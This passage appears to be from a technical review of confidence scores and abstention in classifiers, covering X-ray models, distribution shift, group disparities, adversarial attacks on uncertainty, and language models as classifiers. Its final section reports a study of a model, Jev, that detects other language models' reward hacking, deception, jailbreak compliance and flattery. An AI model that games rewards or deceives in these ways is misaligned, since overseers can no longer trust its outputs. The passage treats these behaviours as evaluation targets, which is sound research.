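DenseNet-121 flagged only one of Stanford's 121 X-rays with edema. Its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82, so a lower threshold would have found many more. The changes went in both directions, so no single adjustment to all the thresholds would have corrected them.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether any score could identify the wrong decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms. In five of the six combinations of network and site, the single score that best separated correct flags from false alarms was the decision margin, the distance between a finding's logit and its threshold. Its AUROC in those five was 0.646 to 0.685. The exception was DenseNet-121 at Stanford, where the margin reached 0.607 and a score based on altered copies of the X-ray reached 0.616.

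The margin therefore detected false alarms about as well at the new sites as at NIH, but it did not work very well at any of them. Of DenseNet-121's flags in Hanoi, 57% were false alarms, and keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced that share to 42%.

A more elaborate score did worse in Hanoi. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, so hospitals could use them to spot decisions based on the wrong part. The study measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added this measure to a combination of confidence scores fitted at NIH. For DenseNet-121, more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at NIH after adjusting for the other scores, so the measure received a weight of −0.071. Refitting the combination in Hanoi gave it a weight of +0.348. Adding the measure with its NIH weight raised the AURC in Hanoi from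 41.5% to 42.7%. Any score fitted to a classifier's past errors, such as ConfidNet or Rel-U, could have the same problem if the relation between its inputs and the errors changes.

### Scores designed for changed data

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, looked for a score that could handle several kinds of error together. Their test sets mixed ordinary images, changed images of known classes, and images of new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong. They proposed two scores that use the logits without a softmax.

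One is the gap between the two largest logits. The other, the geometric margin, first converts each logit into a distance. If the network's last layer has weights $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$ for class $j$, and $h$ is the image's feature vector, this distance is

$$d_j = \frac{w_j \cdot h + b_j}{\lVert w_j \rVert}.$$

The score is the largest distance minus the second largest. Unlike the MSP's ranking, the ranking by either margin does not depend on the temperature.

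Liang and colleagues illustrate the idea with four overlapping clouds of points on a plane, one for each class. The MSP mainly rejects points near the centre, where all four classes meet, while the geometric margin rejects points near any boundary between two classes. A small shift in the data mostly pushes points across the nearest boundary, so the geometric margin rejects many of the resulting errors. If the shift is large enough to mix the classes thoroughly, the geometric margin loses its advantage at high coverage.

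The MSP looks worse in this example than it needs to because the temperature is wrong. The clouds have a variance of 0.15 and their centres are at a distance of 1 from the origin, so dividing the logits by 0.15, or multiplying them by about 6.7, before the softmax gives the true class probabilities. The paper tries multipliers of 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. With 6.7, the MSP would equal the true probability of being right, and no score could rank the original points better.

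The main experiment used EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy. The table gives the AURC.

| Score | Ordinary images | With corrupted images | With new classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 3.4% | 5.9% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Gap between top two logits | 2.4% | 4.8% | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Geometric margin | 2.4% | 4.8% | 11.6% | 5.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 4.6% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 7.2% |

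The margins beat the MSP by about one percentage point in every column, including the one with only ordinary images, so they seem to correct a weakness in this network's MSP that exists even when the data haven't changed. Cattelan and Silva's normalised logits did much the same for other networks. The margins' advantage over the MSP was much larger at low coverage. With new classes in the test set, the average selective risk over the most confident 10% of predictions was 13.1% for the MSP and 1.0% for the gap between the top two logits.

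The last column is weak evidence of how the scores handle new classes, because about 93% of its images are corrupted versions of ordinary ones. A different mixture could favour a different score. The advantage did not extend to every task. On wildlife photographs that included new camera locations, the AURC was 10.0% for the logit gap and 10.1% for the MSP. On product reviews that included new reviewers, it was 14.2% and 14.0% respectively. Liang and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work.

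In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (March 2026) proposed using one score for likely errors and another for unfamiliar inputs. The system accepts a prediction only if both scores are above their thresholds. They tested this on a CIFAR-100 classifier by adding images from other classes. The "near" images were fairly similar photographs, and the "far" images included handwritten digits and textures.

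| Scores | AURC, near images | AURC, far images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 20.3% | 36.8% |
| MSP and nearest-neighbour distance | 19.7% | 33.5% |
| MSP and Gram (a score based on correlations between features) | 20.1% | 31.3% |

The second score helped much more with far images than with near ones. But these figures are optimistic, because the evaluation uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds for each coverage. The second threshold can be set so low that it rejects nothing, which gives the same result as the MSP alone, so adding a second score can never make the measured result worse.

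In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Li and colleagues chose thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits. They combined the MSP with ReAct, a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the F1 score, which is high when the system accepts most of the correct predictions and little else.

| Scores | F1, thresholds from the first mixture | F1, best thresholds for the second mixture |
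|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| Both | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Choosing the thresholds again mattered more than adding a second score. Using both scores raised F1 by 1.1 points over the better single score, but keeping the old thresholds lowered F1 by 5.9 points. In the combined rule, the best threshold for the MSP fell from 0.927 on the first mixture to 0.371 on the second.

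*ShiftGuard* was originally meant to protect a classifier against changed data, but its experiments use only clean CIFAR-10 images. It compares the MSP and entropy with the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.923 for both the MSP and entropy, 0.822 for the distance, and 0.881 for a fitted combination of all three.

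The weaker ranking also reduced the coverage the method could certify. With 1,000 labelled images and a 5% error limit, the method accepted 84.8% of test images using entropy and 80.6% using the three-score combination. With 250 labelled images, it could not certify any threshold for either the distance or the combination. These results come from one training run of one network.

### When abstaining widens the gap between groups

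Even when the data doesn't change, a threshold can help some groups of people or inputs more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found on five image and text datasets that abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gaps between groups. In some groups, accuracy even fell as the system abstained more often.

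This can happen when a network relies on a misleading clue. If most of its training photographs of water birds have water in the background, it may misclassify a water bird on land with high confidence. Rejecting uncertain predictions then removes some of the correct answers for such birds and keeps the confident errors.

The analysis gives each prediction a signed margin, which is its confidence with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The system accepts predictions whose margin is far enough from zero in either direction. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the system accepts margins above 1 or below −1:

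| Group | Average margin | Accuracy without abstaining | Coverage | Accuracy when accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 3 | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Abstaining improves accuracy in groups 1 and 2, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. In group 3, where the classifier is initially wrong more often than right, abstaining lowers accuracy. If 90% of inputs came from group 1 and 10% from group 3, overall accuracy would still rise from 80% to 91%, so it would not reveal the drop in group 3.

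Jones and colleagues proved that for certain symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, accuracy rises with abstention if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. When they trained networks to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in each group.

Pugnana and colleagues found that most methods tend to reject rare classes. This affects who gets an answer, whereas Jones and colleagues measured how accurate the answers are. A system can fail a group in both ways, as it does for group 3 in the example.

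Setting a separate threshold and error limit for each group would solve part of the problem, but it requires enough labelled examples from every group. It also can't help a group like the third one, where a stricter threshold makes the accepted predictions worse. For such a group, the system would have to abstain on every example or use a better classifier.

### Small changes intended to mislead

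Someone may also change the data on purpose. The best-known attacks alter an image slightly so that a network predicts the wrong class. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that small changes can also make the confidence score unreliable while the predicted class stays the same. An operator who monitors only accuracy will not notice such an attack.

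In the ten-prediction example, the worst outcome would be for the three errors to receive the highest confidence. The classifier would still be right 70% of the time, but its seven most confident predictions would include all three errors, raising the selective risk at 70% coverage from 14% to 43%.

Galil and El-Yaniv demonstrated the effect on ImageNet classifiers with the MSP, dropout, ensembles and SelectiveNet. Neither averaging several outputs nor training a separate selection output prevented it. For EfficientNet-B0, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong after the largest changes tested, which were still very small.

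The usual defence against attacks on the predicted class is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered images as well as ordinary ones. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (July 2026) tested whether this also helps networks rank their errors. They compared seven versions of adversarial training under the same conditions, including their own, EV-AT. EV-AT uses evidential deep learning and trains the network to give similar evidence for an image before and after an attack.

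The table shows results for five of the methods on CIFAR-10, with basic changes to the training images such as cropping. The attacked images come from AutoAttack, a standard test of robustness. The AUROCs for failures are approximate, calculated from the reported accuracy and AUGRC using the formula that links the three.

| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
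|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT (basic adversarial training) | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.8% | 12.3% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.5% | 11.3% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 3.7% | 14.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.2% | 10.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Sournac and colleagues conclude that models that are more accurate under attack do not reliably rank their errors better. For example, IKL-AT is 4.6 points more accurate than basic adversarial training on attacked images, but it ranks its errors worse on both clean and attacked images.

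They also write that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong predictions under attack. This seems too strong, because an AUROC above 0.9 means that errors usually receive lower confidence. The AUROC is higher than on clean images, probably because the attack succeeds mostly on images that were already difficult for the network. The larger problem is that almost half of all predictions are wrong, so even a fairly good ranking leaves few that are safe to accept.

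This explains the low coverage in another of their experiments, where three of the earlier methods could answer on only 18% to 26% of attacked images with risk limited to 5%. One of them, TRADES-AWP, had an accuracy of 52% in that setting. A perfect ranking would have allowed it a coverage of about 55%, so better scores could still raise coverage considerably.

EV-AT had the lowest AUGRC in every setting in the main comparison. Its AUGRC averaged 6.5% over clean and attacked images and four kinds of changes to the training images, compared with 7.7% for TRADES-AWP, the best earlier method. It does better than basic adversarial training in the table because it makes fewer errors, since its AUROC is slightly lower. Compared with IKL-AT, it also ranks its errors better.

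The comparison includes no ordinarily trained network, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training recovers in total. AutoAttack is designed to change the predicted class rather than the confidence, so a network that does well in this benchmark may still be vulnerable to the attacks on confidence that Galil and El-Yaniv studied.

### Language models with a fixed set of answers

A language model acts as a classifier when it chooses from a fixed list, as when it takes a multiple-choice test, decides whether a message breaks a rule, or judges another model's answer. Three kinds of confidence score are available. The answer probability comes from the softmax over the possible answers, so its largest value is the MSP. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. Agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the most common answer.

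If the model answers immediately, agreement between runs adds no information beyond the answer probability. Each run is a random draw from the same probabilities, so the share of matching answers only estimates the largest one. With a true probability of 0.8 and ten runs, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Ten runs also allow only a few different values, so many questions get the same score.

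The two scores can differ if the model writes out its reasoning first. The probability of the final answer then depends on that reasoning, and may be close to 1 even if another run would reach a different answer. Agreement across runs reflects this variation but, like disagreement between the networks in an ensemble, it cannot detect a mistake that every run makes.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) gives some evidence on the other two scores. It collects 44 benchmarks of language model misbehavior. One group of these measures how often a model gives wrong answers with at least 80% confidence. The table shows the results for Olmo-3-7B, a small open model.

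| Benchmark | Type of confidence | Confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | answer probability | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| LLM-Uncertainty-Bench | answer probability | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| Verbalized confidence | stated confidence | 102 of 298 (34%) |

Stated confidence looks much less reliable, but the benchmarks use different questions, and harder questions would also produce more confident errors. A fair comparison would measure both kinds of confidence on the same answers.

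Guo and colleagues mainly studied Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that answers questions about a text with probabilities instead of a written reply. They showed Jev the behaviour of five small language models and asked whether that behaviour included a particular failure, such as flattery, deception or helping with a harmful request. With one standard yes-or-no question per benchmark, Jev's median AUROC for recognising failures was 0.886.

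Much of this information was in the probabilities. When Jev chose between "yes", "no" and "undetermined", keeping only its answer and not the probability lowered the AUROC by 0.084 on average.

As with the X-rays, the ranking transferred better than the threshold. Jev's expected calibration error was 4.7% across all benchmarks combined, but the median for individual benchmarks was 16.8%. Even a perfectly calibrated score would have shown an error of about 7.4% on samples of this size. Jev's average probability was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the combined figure.

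Choosing a new threshold from ten labelled examples raised the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793, while a correction that used no labels lowered the score. On the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, however, the new threshold lowered F1 by 0.025. Most of the gain came from benchmarks where Jev ranked the cases well but rarely gave a failure a probability above 50%.

A good AUROC did not always lead to good decisions. On replies to harmful requests written by GPT-3.5, Jev and an automatic judge ranked the replies about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.928 and 0.938. But Jev's decisions agreed less with those of human raters, scoring 0.668 compared with the judge's 0.790 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best possible threshold raised Jev's agreement only to 0.688.

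Guo and colleagues then tested whether Jev's confidence could show which of its own decisions were wrong. For a yes-or-no question, they measured confidence as the distance between the probability of "yes" and 0.5. This ranks decisions exactly as the MSP does. Accuracy was 80.6% over all decisions and 93.1% over the most confident half. But the result varied greatly between types of failure:

| Type of failure | AUROC for Jev's own errors |
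|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing the task) | 0.878 |
| Jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) | 0.846 |
| Deception | 0.807 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 0.575 |
| Social bias | 0.355 |

On social bias, confidence was worse than chance at detecting errors, and all of the most confident 10% of decisions were wrong. About 90% of these cases were labelled "biased", but Jev gave them an average probability of only 35%. If Jev gives a biased case a probability of 5%, its answer is a very confident "no", which is wrong, while a probability of 60% is an uncertain "yes", which is right.

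The main fault lies in the threshold of 0.5, so reversing the confidence score would be a poor remedy. On the two social-bias benchmarks with enough examples of both kinds, Jev's probabilities still ranked biased cases above unbiased ones, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.89. Fitting the threshold to labelled examples raised the median F1 score on these benchmarks from 0.22 to 0.85. But flagging every case would have scored 0.87, so Jev had no practical advantage on this measure.

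The social-bias result also rests on only 199 benchmark cases, labelled by another language model whose judgements nobody has checked against people's. The labels record whether a model's outputs for two demographic groups differ in a stereotyped way. According to Guo and colleagues, the standard question doesn't describe what these labels measure.

Some of Jev's other apparent errors also came from the labels. One benchmark for flattery records whether an answer is correct, not whether the model gave in to the user. Showing Jev the correct answer raised its AUROC from 0.540 to 0.941 on these official labels. On new labels for whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, showing the correct answer lowered the AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288, which is worse than chance. Only 15 of the 150 cases were positive under the new labels, so the AUROCs on them are imprecise.
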